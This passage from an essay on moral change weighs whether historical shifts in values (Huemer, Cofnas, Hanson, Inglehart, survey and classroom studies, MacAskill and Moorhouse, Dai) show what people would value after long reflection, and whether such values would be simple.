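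The history of the Catholic Church supports his claim that traditions change in the process. In 1864 Pius IX condemned the proposition that everyone is free to adopt the religion he judges to be true. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a right and based it on human dignity. The Church kept its own reasons for believing in that dignity, such as the creation of man in God's image, and did not become liberal or Protestant. If the other traditions change in the same way, the shared part of morality becomes shorter to state, but the whole does not, because each tradition keeps its own grounds.

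### Weber's conflicting spheres

Max Weber thought that modern reflection drives values apart. In a 1915 essay on religious rejections of the world, he described religion, the economy, politics, art, erotic love and knowledge as spheres of life. People in traditional societies don't separate these spheres sharply. As people pursue each one more consistently, its standards become clearer, and so do its conflicts with the others.

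In Weber's example for the economy, a religion that teaches brotherly love can make demands about how a master treats his slave, because the two know each other. It can do much less about relations between mortgage holders and the banks' debtors, who change constantly and never meet. The market works by disregarding who people are, and it will do so more thoroughly as people think harder about how to run it well. Those who think harder about brotherly love will object more strongly.

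Weber's lecture *Science as a Vocation* (1917) concludes that the spheres of value resemble gods at war, and that science can't choose between them. By the yardstick, the number of values stays about the same while the need for priorities grows. Six spheres form fifteen pairs that can conflict. A fixed ranking of the six takes about 9.5 bits to specify, since there are 720 possible orders. But few people would let politics prevail over love every time, and specifying the exceptions takes more bits.

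Weber's theory can explain why many people object to the rich man's offer to a destitute woman but not to the hungry labourer's contract, a difference that the harm principle couldn't explain. If love and the market have separate standards, desperation is an ordinary reason to enter the market but a corrupt reason to enter a loving relationship. The judgement is then about the boundary between love and the market, and a better definition of consent won't replace it.

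Some of the evidence counts against him. His spheres should have made agreement on human rights impossible, at least across religions and economic systems, yet governments agreed on a long list. They did so by using general words, as Parsons would expect, and the conflicts returned when courts had to apply those words. In Manuel Wackenheim's case, for example, both he and the French authorities appealed to dignity.

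## How much of the change was caused by reflection

Parsons and Weber explain the shape of modern morality without supposing that anyone was persuaded. Parsons's nurses and bus drivers would need abstract shared values even if nobody had ever argued for them. If causes like these produced most moral change, history gives us little evidence about idealized values, because it shows what people would value after reflection only to the extent that reflection caused the change.

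Suppose two navies stop flogging sailors in the same decade. In the first, officers read sailors' accounts of the punishment, look for a reason to keep it and don't find a good one. In the second, steam replaces sail, the ships need trained mechanics, and mechanics won't enlist where captains can flog them. Both rulebooks now ban flogging, so an observer who saw only the rulebooks couldn't tell which navy had reflected. But the second navy might well bring flogging back if mechanics became plentiful and desperate for work.

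### Huemer's argument from the liberal trend

The American philosopher Michael Huemer thinks people changed their values because they were learning. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* he begins with how many attitudes have changed together. Within a few centuries most societies came to condemn slavery, torture, racial segregation and wars of conquest. Democracy, which by modern standards existed nowhere in 1800, spread to about half the world's countries. Huemer calls this a movement towards liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook that holds that persons are moral equals, that individuals deserve respect for their dignity, and that gratuitous coercion and violence are wrong.

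Huemer claims that equality, dignity and opposition to violence form one coherent outlook. For contrast he invents "schliberalism", which holds that fetuses have rights, that pleasure is good and that people may break promises. These beliefs are unrelated, whereas the liberal commitments fit together, so Huemer thinks the rise of the liberal commitments needs a shared explanation. If slavery ended because factories made it unprofitable, and women gained the vote for some unrelated reason, it would be a remarkable coincidence that both changes suited the same outlook.

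Huemer argues that the change was far too quick for genes to explain. A fall in the birth rate among racists, for example, can't explain why Americans abandoned segregation in the 1960s. He argues that culture can't be the whole explanation either, since "our culture changed" only restates what needs explaining. He concludes that people have a fallible ability to recognize moral truths, much as they recognize mathematical truths, and that slavery ended because it was unjust and people gradually noticed.

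Huemer thinks people were slow to notice moral errors because even the least biased can move only a short distance from what their neighbours believe. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that the state should tolerate other religions, but he excluded atheists because he thought a person who didn't fear God couldn't be bound by an oath. Once most people accepted Locke's position, reformers could ask why it excluded atheists. Huemer expects reformers to win more often than they lose, partly because they reason better than their opponents and partly because they tend to be writers, professors and leaders.

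On this account reflection caused the change, although only a few people reflected much. But it doesn't follow that reflection leads to simple values. Huemer expects moral theory to become "more subtle, complex, and technical", as scientific theories do. His evidence is that Judith Jarvis Thomson's work is far more intricate than Plato's discussion of the good. The liberal outlook isn't a single principle either. Its commitments all rule out slavery, but they can conflict when a state taxes rich parents to pay for poor children's schools, and the word "gratuitous" doesn't settle which coercion is justified.

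The trend is also less uniform than Huemer suggests. He finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. But in 1900 an American could buy cocaine without breaking federal law, and a traveller could cross most of Europe without a passport. Governments now use a lot of force against drug dealers and unauthorized migrants, and many voters want them to use more. Huemer could answer that this coercion isn't gratuitous, but then we have to decide which coercion is justified before we can describe the trend.

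### Convergence without discovery

*A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas 2019) attributes the same trend to self-interest and empathy. Most people dislike being bullied, and when the majority gains power it makes rules against bullying. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that nomadic foragers everywhere stop any man from giving orders to other men. If their ancestors did the same, equality among men is very old, farming states suppressed it for thousands of years, and the modern trend is partly a return to it.

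Cofnas thinks that claims to equality then spread from group to group. American colonists demanded equality with the British while keeping their slaves. In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett heard someone read out the new Massachusetts constitution, which declared that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. If the colonists had recognized a moral truth, Cofnas asks, why didn't they see that it covered her? He infers that both sides were pursuing their own interests.

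That may be right about their motives, but a person's motive for making an argument doesn't settle whether it persuaded anyone. Bett argued that the constitution said "all men" and listed no exceptions, so the court had to free her or explain why she didn't count. Singer thinks self-interested reasoning widens the moral circle in this way.

Cofnas's second cause is empathy, which he thinks grows as life becomes safer. Better policing makes violence rarer, and people who seldom see violence react more strongly to it. Medieval crowds watched executioners burn criminals alive. Later generations objected first to the burning, then to hanging people in public, and in many countries to execution itself. Cofnas argues that empathy can't be a guide to moral truth, because it evolved for other reasons. This matters less for idealized values, because a man who starts to care about captives after learning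 how slave ships carried them has revised his values in response to information, whatever the evolutionary origin of his sympathy.

In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) denies that the convergence was much of a coincidence. Campaigners against slavery, racism and the subjection of women borrowed each other's arguments and tactics, and states used example, negotiation and force to push each other to reform. Many societies also went through the same events, such as industrialization and two world wars, and faced similar problems afterwards.

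Unlike Cofnas, Hopster thinks reasoning played a large part in the change. His main example, from the philosopher Victor Kumar, is a dog owner who eats meat. A friend asks her how factory farming differs from dog fighting, which she abhors. She can condemn both, stop condemning dog fighting or find a relevant difference, but few people are willing to say they don't mind being inconsistent. Hopster thinks demands for consistency caused much of the change, and that they could do so even if there were no moral facts. He admits that these demands don't determine the direction of change, since a person can also become consistent by caring about fewer beings.

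Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, lists ways people come to agree without good reasons. In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light had moved. The light was still, but the darkness made it seem to move. People gave very different answers when alone and similar ones after hearing each other's. In another case, Christians and Jews in early Islamic states could escape a special tax by converting, and their descendants held the new faith sincerely. Hassan concludes that anyone who treats moral convergence as evidence has to show that argument caused it, and that people accepted the arguments because they were good rather than because the speaker was charming or dissent was risky.

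Huemer's critics mostly argue about moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Whether argument caused the change is a separate question, and either answer is compatible with moral realism being true or false.

| | There are independent moral truths | There are none |
|---|---|---|
| Argument did much of the work | Huemer | Hopster, who adds material causes |
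| Other causes did most of the work | Liberalism is true but spread for other reasons | Cofnas's explanation |

Moral changes bear on idealized values only if reflection caused them. If people changed their minds by reasoning about whether their views were consistent, the historical record is evidence of what reflection does, even if there is no moral truth for it to discover.

### Wealth, security and energy

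The economist Robin Hanson argues that Huemer's explanation fits the data badly. In *Testing Moral Progress* he points out that one of the two main ways values differ between countries is closely related to national wealth. Richer countries hold more liberal values at any given time, countries become more liberal as they grow richer, and those that get rich unusually fast also change their values unusually fast. If the whole world were slowly learning moral truths, people would learn from each other, and rich and poor countries shouldn't differ so much.

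He also argues from probability. If you think a practice is 40 per cent likely to be wrong, but expect tomorrow's evidence to raise that to 60 per cent, you should already think it 60 per cent likely today. For a rational person, the expected rises and falls in her confidence must balance, so her opinion should move up and down as she learns, but moral opinion has moved steadily in one direction.

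This argument is weaker than Hanson's evidence about wealth because it describes an ideally rational learner. If thousands of people hear the same good argument at different times, the share who accept it will rise steadily. Hanson anticipates this objection and replies that people know roughly what others believe and should take it into account at once. Huemer assumes that most people are too biased to do so.

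The best-known research on wealth and values is by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. In 1970 Inglehart surveyed people in six Western European countries, asking them to choose the two most important of four goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. Among people over 65, those who chose the first two outnumbered those who chose the last two by more than ten to one. Among those who had grown up after the Second World War, the two groups were about equal. In later surveys, the younger generations mostly kept their priorities as they aged. Inglehart concluded that people who grow up secure take survival for granted and care more about self-expression.

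In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Inglehart and Welzel extended this to about eighty societies. They argued that industrialization makes people more secular, and that the later shift to service and office work makes them more tolerant, trusting and eager to take part in politics. A country's religious and political past still matters, so a historically Protestant country and a formerly communist one may have different values even at the same income.

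On this theory, people want both order and free speech throughout, and prosperity changes which they put first. It isn't obvious whether this counts against reflection. A woman who stops worrying about food hasn't heard a new argument. But frightened people reflect badly, and anyone who imagines people's values after long thought presumably imagines them fed and safe. Security might therefore change people's priorities directly and also remove a distortion from their reflection. Hanson, however, says that within a country the people with more liberal values aren't richer on average. If so, any effect wealth has on values is on whole societies, and an individual's own comfort matters less than Inglehart's theory suggests.

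The historian Ian Morris proposes a more basic cause, the amount of energy a society captures. *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) argues that this determines how people can live together, and that values suited to that way of life prevail. Morris builds on estimates that hunters used about 5,000 kilocalories per person a day, advanced farmers about 26,000 and Americans around 1970 about 230,000, counting food, fuel and all other uses. In his account, large-scale farming required many people to obey a few, so farmers came to approve of kings and obedient wives, while factories and offices work better with mobile, educated workers of both sexes.

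| Way of life | Political inequality | Inequality of wealth | Inequality of the sexes | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | Bad | Bad | Middling | Middling |
| Farmers | Good | Good | Good | Middling |
| Fossil-fuel users | Bad | Middling | Bad | Bad |

In Morris's scheme, values become neither simpler nor more elaborate. He describes each way of life by its answers to the same four questions, with three possible answers to each, so any set of answers takes log2(81), about 6.3 bits, to state. If the source of energy determines the answers, more reflection won't change them, but a new source of energy might.

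His theory works best for averages over thousands of years. It can't easily explain why societies with similar economies, such as the northern and southern United States in 1960, disagreed so sharply about race. In a reply printed in the book, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that values can guide people only if those people believe the values are justified. A farmer obeyed his king because he thought the king had a right to rule, and somebody could challenge that belief.

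### A reversal under pressure

The history of Mormon polygamy shows that outside pressure can change a group's values. In 1852 the church's leaders announced that God had commanded some men to take several wives. Congress outlawed the practice in 1862, and in the 1880s federal courts sent about a thousand Mormon men to prison. An 1887 act dissolved the church as a legal corporation and let the government seize most of its property. The Supreme Court upheld the act in May 1890. That September the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, declared that he would obey the laws against polygamy and advised members to do the same. He wrote in his journal that he was acting for the temporal salvation of the church.

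Some leaders kept performing plural marriages in secret until the church began to expel people for it after 1904. In a 2011 Pew Research Center survey, 86 per cent of American Mormons called polygamy morally wrong.

Woodruff's generation gave up plural marriage mostly because of the threat from federal marshals, and their great-grandchildren sincerely believe it is wrong. A historian who compared only the beliefs of 1850 and 2011 might conclude that people gave it up because it didn't fit the rest of their morality, as Ngo's account predicts. The theology changed much less, since the revelation on plural marriage is still in the church's scriptures.

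Mormons themselves would describe the change as a new revelation. They may also have found good reasons for monogamy after adopting it. Anderson's idea of experiments in living allows for this, because people can learn from an arrangement they didn't choose. So pressure at the start doesn't rule out reflection later, but we can't tell from the final agreement which came first.

### Values since 1981

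Huemer's argument depends on values converging, but in 2024 the psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev reported that values have diverged since 1981. They used World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to the 40 questions about values that interviewers had asked in all seven rounds. For each question, they calculated every country's average answer and measured how far apart the averages were in each round.

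Countries moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61 per cent on euthanasia. The largest increases were on questions about tolerance and obedience, which are close to Huemer's liberal commitments. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 per cent when interviewers first asked to 18 per cent in the latest round, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

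Wealth explains only part of the change in values. Average income doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 in 2000 to $50,000 in 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose more in Canada. On a scale from 0 to 1, it went from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Richer countries had more distinctive values in Europe, but there was no clear relationship in Asia or Africa. Neighbouring countries grew more alike, and so did countries with similar religions.

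These results are awkward for both Inglehart and Huemer, but countries can diverge for a while on the way to agreement. Suppose ten countries all reject something and then come to accept it one at a time. They will differ most when five have changed, and less after that. Hong Kong and Canada fit this pattern, since they moved in the same direction at different speeds, and most of the divergence happened before the last three rounds. But Pakistan moved the other way on obedience, which doesn't fit. Forty years is also a short period, and the survey has no questions about slavery or torture, where Huemer's evidence is strongest.

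If the spread lasts, it supports Dai's expectation that people who start from different intuitions will end in different places. However, we can't conclude that reflection drives people apart, because the spread also has other causes, including government bans on discussing homosexuality. For the same reason, we couldn't conclude from agreement that reflection brings people together.

### Arguments that everyone accepts

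There is better evidence that argument moves opinion within one country. In 2019 Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova and colleagues compared 44 years of American polls on moral issues with the kinds of argument available to each side. Psychologists had found that both liberals and conservatives, in the American sense, care about harm and fairness, while authority, loyalty and purity matter mainly to conservatives. The team therefore predicted that a position would gain support if arguments about harm or fairness supported it better than its opposite, and that a larger advantage would mean faster gains.

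Researchers measured a position's advantage by asking volunteers which kinds of argument fit each side of an issue. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, describe a later version that uses four generally accepted kinds: harm, violence, fairness and liberty. If a volunteer thinks that two of the four support "yes" and one supports "no", the advantage of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. Liberals and conservatives largely agree about which arguments fit which position, whatever they think of the position. Across 27 issues, the scores based on their answers had a correlation of 0.92, where the maximum is 1.

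The predictions held. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that the 2019 study covered 74 issues and gives same-sex marriage as an example of quick change, because its supporters appeal to fairness while its opponents appeal to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia and on banning pornography moves slowly because both sides have strong arguments. The researchers have also predicted how opinion would change between survey rounds several years apart.

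A simplified version of their model shows why opinion drifts. Suppose the case for a reform rests only on fairness, the case against it rests only on purity, and 20 per cent of both liberals and conservatives support it at first. Each year one person in ten hears the argument against their own position and changes sides if they accept that kind of argument. Liberals accept only the fairness argument, so they can move only towards the reform, and after ten years 72 per cent of them support it. Conservatives accept both arguments, so they move both ways. Their support rises to 47 per cent after ten years and would level off at half. It would rise above half only if they heard the fairness argument more often than the purity argument, which happens when they talk to liberals.

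Eriksson and colleagues tested this using two American surveys, with 4,395 and 17,653 respondents. Liberals who often discussed politics were more likely to hold liberal opinions than liberals who seldom did, especially on issues where those opinions had a large advantage in arguments. Among conservatives, the difference was small. People with strong opinions may talk more, so the surveys can't prove that talking changed anyone's mind. In an experiment reported in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments for positions on nine issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while conservative arguments mostly persuaded people who were already conservative.

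In this theory, a value such as purity disappears from public morality because too few listeners share it, even if it fits perfectly with the other values of those who do. Ngo doesn't consider this mechanism, which would make shared morality simpler without making anyone's private morality more systematic. The simplification would also stop early, since four kinds of accepted argument remain, and the drift slows down where they conflict, as on euthanasia.

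The theory has limits. Strimling says in the Nautilus article *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective?* that people also have to make sure the question is being discussed, so an argument can be available for decades without having any effect. The theory also doesn't explain why Republicans have become much less accepting of same-sex relations since 2022, even though the arguments on each side were much the same as before.

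### Students who studied meat

The classroom trial by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer is a more direct test, because the researchers decided who heard the argument against eating meat. The students who heard it bought somewhat less meat afterwards, and the others did not. Each of the 1,332 students read one article, could watch a video, and took part in a fifty-minute discussion. The evidence on purchases came from 13,642 receipts for 495 of them. Students might answer questions in a way that pleases their teachers, but they probably didn't choose their lunches for that reason.

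The researchers couldn't tell which part of the teaching had worked, so they ran a second study with 730 students. All the students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by James Rachels, and half also saw a film with footage from factory farms. The share who thought it unethical to eat factory-farmed meat rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film made no detectable difference. Receipts for a smaller group again showed that students bought less meat afterwards. This suggests that the reading and discussion were enough without the film, although the study had no comparison group that studied another topic.

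In a separate trial, the economist Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave students a fifty-minute talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. They also bought less meat than a comparison group, by about five percentage points, and were still buying less three years later. The talk gave them facts more than moral principles, so they were probably applying concerns they already had. In this report's terms, the students acquired a derived norm.

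These effects are small, and most students in every group went on eating meat. But they came from about an hour of teaching, and the trials rule out the obvious alternative causes, since the groups were equally wealthy and lived in the same society. The trials can't show what years of argument would do, because the students heard one side for an hour, while a society can hear both sides for a century.

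### Wider categories without reflection

Some elaboration may need no argument. In 2016 the Australian psychologist Nick Haslam described "concept creep" in six terms psychologists use: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. Psychologists had extended each term to new kinds of case and to milder ones. "Bullying", for example, had referred to children at school, but psychologists came to apply it to adults at work and to messages online. In 1980 American psychiatrists defined a traumatic event as one that would distress almost anyone, but later definitions and everyday use include much less extreme events.

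Haslam suspected that people had become more sensitive to harm, which could be moral progress, but an experiment suggests that people may instead widen a concept because examples of it have become rarer. David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed volunteers a thousand dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers gradually made blue dots rarer for some volunteers, those volunteers began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers had warned them of the change, told them to be consistent and offered them money for it.

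The same happened with moral judgements. Volunteers acted as an ethics committee and decided whether to allow proposed experiments. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, the volunteers rejected more of the ambiguous ones, though none of them had heard an argument against such proposals. They apparently judged each proposal by comparison with recent ones, so their standard shifted as the proposals changed.

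Something similar could happen to a whole society. If assault becomes rare, people may begin to call shoving violence, and if open racism becomes rare, they may notice milder kinds. Cofnas proposes a related mechanism, in which safer people react more strongly to violence. People would then feel that they had discovered wrongs their grandparents missed, when only their standard of comparison had changed.

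As with affirmative consent, moving a boundary along a single scale doesn't lengthen a morality, but extending a concept to new kinds of case can. Whether people extended "bullying" to the workplace by reflection depends on whether they can give a reason. Here they can, because a manager who humiliates a clerk every day has the same kind of power over her as an older child has over a younger one. The experiments also suggest a way to test whether a judgement is based on reasons. When the researchers made blue dots more common, the volunteers narrowed the category again, but a judgement based on reasons shouldn't change when serious cases become more common. People who think workplace bullying is wrong should still think so during a war, even if they have less time to complain about it.

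### Dividing the credit

We can't say what percentage of moral change reflection caused, because the effect of each cause depends on the others. For example, support for abolishing a practice might depend both on whether people have heard a good argument against it and on whether they can afford to do without it.

| Share in favour of abolition | Can't afford it | Can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Haven't heard the argument | 10% | 15% |
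| Have heard the argument | 15% | 60% |

Suppose an argument and rising wealth together increase support for a moral change by 50 points. If people hear the argument first, it adds 5 points, and wealth then adds 45. If they get rich first, wealth adds 5 points, and the argument then adds 45. Whichever cause comes second seems responsible for nearly all of the increase. So the fact that people knew the arguments against Atlantic slavery long before they acted doesn't show that the arguments had no effect.

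The effect of reflection is easier to see in cases where the rival causes were absent or worked against the change. Animals are the clearest case. Hens can't demand better treatment, so the self-interest that Cofnas describes can't have helped them. Wealth worked against them, since people eat more meat as they get richer, and it paid for the factory farms. The laws that now protect hens exist because people felt sympathy for them or accepted an argument about them, and the classroom trials show that argument can have this effect. Rivers and rare parrots can't demand protection either, but wealth probably helped them, because richer countries can more easily afford to leave forests standing.

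Enslaved people, workers and women, by contrast, fought for their own claims, and their opponents often gave in to pressure as well as to reasons. In these cases the rule about who counts became shorter. Animals couldn't fight for themselves, so change depended more on sympathy and argument. People weighed animals unevenly and added the survival of species to their concerns, which made their morality longer. This comparison rests on only a few cases, and Singer would say that people haven't finished reflecting on animals. But the best examples of simplification are also the ones in which it is hardest to separate the effects of reflection from those of power.

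## What the record predicts about idealized values

Predicting idealized values from moral history means using what societies did over about three centuries to infer what people would value after reflecting for as long as they liked. The inference looks like this.

1. Moral codes have changed in a recognizable direction.
2. Reflection caused much of the change.
3. The changes we know about are a fair sample of what reflection does, and we didn't pick them because they led to our own values.
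4. Further reflection would keep moving values in the same direction.
5. What happens to a society's shared morality also happens to the values of the people in it.
6. Therefore people's idealized values lie further along in that direction.

The first premise is only partly true, because the rule about which humans count became shorter while the rules about animals and nature became longer. The second premise is hardest to establish for slavery and the other cases where the people who benefited from the change could fight for themselves. The next three premises also have problems.

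### Judging the past by present standards

Because we hold modern values, it is unsurprising that history seems to have moved towards them. Forethought calls this trivial, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a society's values change at random, moving one step of fixed length in a random direction every decade. After thirty decades, a historian measures how far each earlier decade's values were from her own. Measured in steps, the squared distance averages 30 at the start, 20 after ten decades, 10 after twenty and zero at the end. She sees three centuries of steady progress towards the truth even though the changes were random, while someone who still held the original values would see steady decline.

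In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky reports a related objection to his wish to act in ways that will look good after much more moral progress. Critics ask why they should care what future generations think, since those generations will disagree with them about many things. One reply is that we should defer only to conclusions that people reach by methods we already trust, such as hearing both sides, and not favor a view because it came later. But then we need to know which past changes came about by those methods, which brings us back to the second premise.

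This is a more serious problem for claims about progress than for claims about simplicity, because we can measure the length of a moral code without approving of it. But present standards still affect which changes we measure. Americans, for example, have much smaller families than they did two centuries ago. Forethought notes that if their fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the population would now be over a billion. A total utilitarian could regard the change as an enormous loss of happiness. Many religious communities once considered having children a duty, and few people in rich countries now do. The table of cases omits this dropped obligation because hardly anyone remembers it as a moral reform.

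Another problem is that the length of a moral code depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. A Virginia planter in 1850 could use the single word "household" for what masters, wives, children and slaves owed each other. We need several sentences to explain those duties, so his code looks longer to us than it did to him.

### From a few centuries to a long future

In Forethought's essay on convergence, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether, under good conditions, most people with power would reach the same accurate view of what makes the future good and act on it. They think this is unlikely, and they consider today's moral agreement weak evidence that this would happen.

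People with different ultimate aims almost all want health, wealth and freedom, because these are useful for nearly any purpose. Hedonists think that only pleasure makes a life good, while desire theorists think that a good life consists in getting what one wants. Both would dig a well in a village without clean water, but they would begin to disagree once the villagers were healthy. If a woman wants to climb mountains even though she is cold and frightened most of the time she is climbing, hedonists would steer her towards another hobby, while desire theorists would buy her a better rope. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such differences to grow as technology improves, until the hedonist's ideal life might be undifferentiated bliss with hardly any wants left to satisfy.

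Some of the agreement about human rights is about things useful to a Thomist, a Marxist and a liberal alike, such as food, schooling and protection from arbitrary arrest. Their agreement on these shows little about what each would want once everyone had them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. They picture reflection as an at least partly random walk from a shared starting point. Two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot must still be close together, but that is no reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles.

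How far apart the walkers end up depends on what moves them besides chance. If each takes steps of length one in random directions, the typical distance between them after n steps is √(2n), about 14 after a hundred steps and 141 after ten thousand. If good arguments also push both of them a tenth of a step in the same direction each time, they still end up about 141 apart after ten thousand steps. But both are then about a thousand steps from where they began, so seen from their starting point they seem to have gone to much the same place. If the arguments instead draw them towards a fixed point, removing a tenth of their remaining distance from it at each step, the typical gap between them never grows beyond about 3.

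The random walk therefore leads to wide disagreement only if arguments don't consistently move people in the same direction. There is some evidence that they do, since arguments about harm and fairness persuade both liberals and conservatives in America. But MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the liberal trend may have been one contingent wave, which might have gone differently if Germany had won the Second World War. If so, the trend is weak evidence of where arguments lead.

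### Simple values in different places

Even people who agreed on a moral theory could disagree about what to do. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want the largest possible total of pleasure minus pain. They could still disagree about which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has had yet, and about which brains or other physical structures produce the most of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these open choices free parameters. People who aren't utilitarians face more of them, such as whether anything besides welfare matters and how much of one good is worth giving up for another. Reflection has free parameters too, since each person has to decide how much weight to give her intuitions against a theory's simplicity and how far she is willing to move from her present values.

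If there are no moral truths independent of what people want, MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason for different people to choose the same settings. If there are such truths, they think these would probably seem very strange to most people, so people might not want to act on them even after learning them.

This argument is about agreement, and it leaves open whether each person's values would be simple. Suppose someone's values consist of one principle with ten open choices and eight possible settings for each. Those values are very simple, because thirty bits specify all the settings. But the settings allow more than a billion combinations, and if a million people chose theirs independently, describing everyone's values would take thirty million bits. If the million people instead all cared about the same forty goods, at ten bits each, a single description of four hundred bits would cover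 everyone. Reflection could therefore simplify each person's values while making humanity's values as a whole much harder to state.

People whose values sound nearly the same can also be harder to reconcile than people whose values differ entirely. In an example from Forethought, two people agree that worship matters most but worship different gods. Either could compromise more easily with someone who cares mainly about the environment than with the other.

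### From a society to one person

The fifth premise moves from a society's shared morality to the values of individuals, but a shared morality can shrink while nobody's own values change. Suppose everyone in a village holds the same ten values. Half of them leave, and the newcomers who replace them all hold another set of ten, four of which are the same. The villagers now share only four values, though together they hold sixteen. Nobody has reflected, and nobody's values have become simpler. Some of the simplification in public morality since 1800 may have happened this way, as states came to govern people of more religions and ways of life.

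Societies can also change without many of their members changing their minds. British opinion on sex before marriage shifted mainly because younger people replaced older ones. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013) suggests this is normal. Its author has found it almost impossible to change the moral views of anyone over about 25, and says the core of his own view was in place by age 19. This evidence is informal, and there are exceptions such as Singer, who switched from one form of utilitarianism to another late in his career.

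If people's views do harden early, the result of long reflection depends on what they met first. The essay compares this to sledding on fresh snow, where it is easiest to fall back into the first tracks. It concludes that a person could settle into any of many stable positions, depending on whether they studied philosophy, biology or international relations. As a partial remedy, it considers running the process from many starting points to see which positions are common and which never last. The history of societies is a rough version of this experiment. The acceptance of slavery has not lasted under modern conditions, but it was stable for thousands of years before that.

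### Dropping the judgements that don't fit

Dai has suggested that a person might come to simplify her values by applying to morality a habit of thought that works well elsewhere. People's guesses about which of two shapes is bigger mostly match the mathematical idea of area. If you explain the idea to someone and show her the few guesses that don't match, she will probably decide that she misjudged those shapes. Dai thinks that when most of people's moral intuitions fit a pattern, they likewise assume the rest are mistakes and replace them with whatever the pattern implies.

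This could explain why people who reason alike become utilitarians in some cases and egoists in others. They may start with different intuitions, or they may meet the theories in a different order. Suppose a student has ten firm judgements and accepts the first theory that fits at least seven of them. Theory A fits the first eight and theory B fits the last eight, so she could accept either. If she meets A first, she reverses her ninth and tenth judgements to match it. B now conflicts with those two judgements as well as her first two, so it fits only six and she rejects it. If she had met B first, she would have rejected A. The philosophers whose principles depended on the order in which they read trolley cases may have done something similar on a small scale.

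One of Dai's readers doubted that people adopt simple theories, and thought they keep their complicated motives but profess a simple framework because it helps them win arguments and allies. Every simple theory demands extreme conduct when followed far enough, and few people behave that way. Dai answered that people who adopt a theory do shift their intuitions and actions towards it. The reader agreed, but thought the shift was small. Another reader thought that people usually reclassify the judgements that don't fit as useful means to something else, instead of discarding them. Singer does this when he keeps ordinary moral rules as aids to equal consideration.

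Dai did not recommend the habit. He found it suspicious that the same way of thinking leads to such different theories, and he did not want to commit irreversibly to any of them until he understood why. Anyone reflecting with full information would also know about this problem, and might become more reluctant to drop a judgement merely because it doesn't fit with the others.

### Whether complex values would survive

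Defenders of the complexity thesis also replied to Dai's original challenge. One repeated the counting argument, that simple values are improbable before we look at any evidence, and pointed out that human brains hold a great deal of information. He thought expecting all of it to reduce to a short summary was like expecting the air molecules in a room to gather in one corner on a regular grid.

This assumes that nothing arranges the molecules. Air molecules don't form a grid, but water molecules do when water freezes. If reflection works as Dai describes, with people repeatedly replacing judgements that don't fit a pattern, it may be more like freezing. The argument from probability therefore can't settle the question without an account of how people reflect.

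Another reply was that some values, such as love of one's family, lead people to keep them when they reflect. The reader who made it added that such attachments are hardly more arbitrary than any version of hedonism precise enough to act on. A hedonist has to decide whether two identical minds having the same pleasant experience count twice, and whether a machine feels more pleasure if it stores a larger number for it. If reflection would remove love of one's family because it is arbitrary, it might remove the hedonist's answers too.

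A fair objection is that a belief can also lead its holder to dismiss challenges to it. A conspiracy theorist may treat every denial as proof of the conspiracy, but that gives him no reason to keep believing in it.

A man who considered refusing a duel would have asked whether refusing was honourable, so he would have judged any change in his idea of honour by the idea he already held. Duelling died out anyway, partly because his grandsons grew up with a different idea of honour. A value can therefore resist change within one mind and still disappear over generations. If so, moral history exaggerates how much an individual would give up by reflecting alone for a very long time, because she would not be replaced by a new generation with different values.

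### Whether simplicity is evidence of truth

Dai's comparison with area works because there are facts about area, and anyone can check a guess by cutting up the shapes. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams asked why anyone should expect the truth about ethics to be simple, even if there is one. He saw no reason to think one or two concepts, such as duty or a good state of affairs, would be enough to describe it.

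Michael Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* offers a possible answer, based on how scientists compare hypotheses. Suppose we judge that ten kinds of act are wrong, including injuring people and breaking promises. If each kind has its own separate moral status, there are 1,024 possible combinations of right and wrong, and only one matches our judgements. If a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong, and there are twenty candidates for that feature, there are only twenty possibilities. A match is about fifty times more likely with a single feature, so we should believe there is one unless we thought that far less likely to begin with.

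That advantage shrinks quickly with each judgement the feature fails to fit. By the same reasoning, if each of our ten judgements has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a single feature that fits all ten is favoured by about 18 to 1, and one that fits nine by about 2 to 1. The odds are more than 4 to 1 against one that fits only eight.

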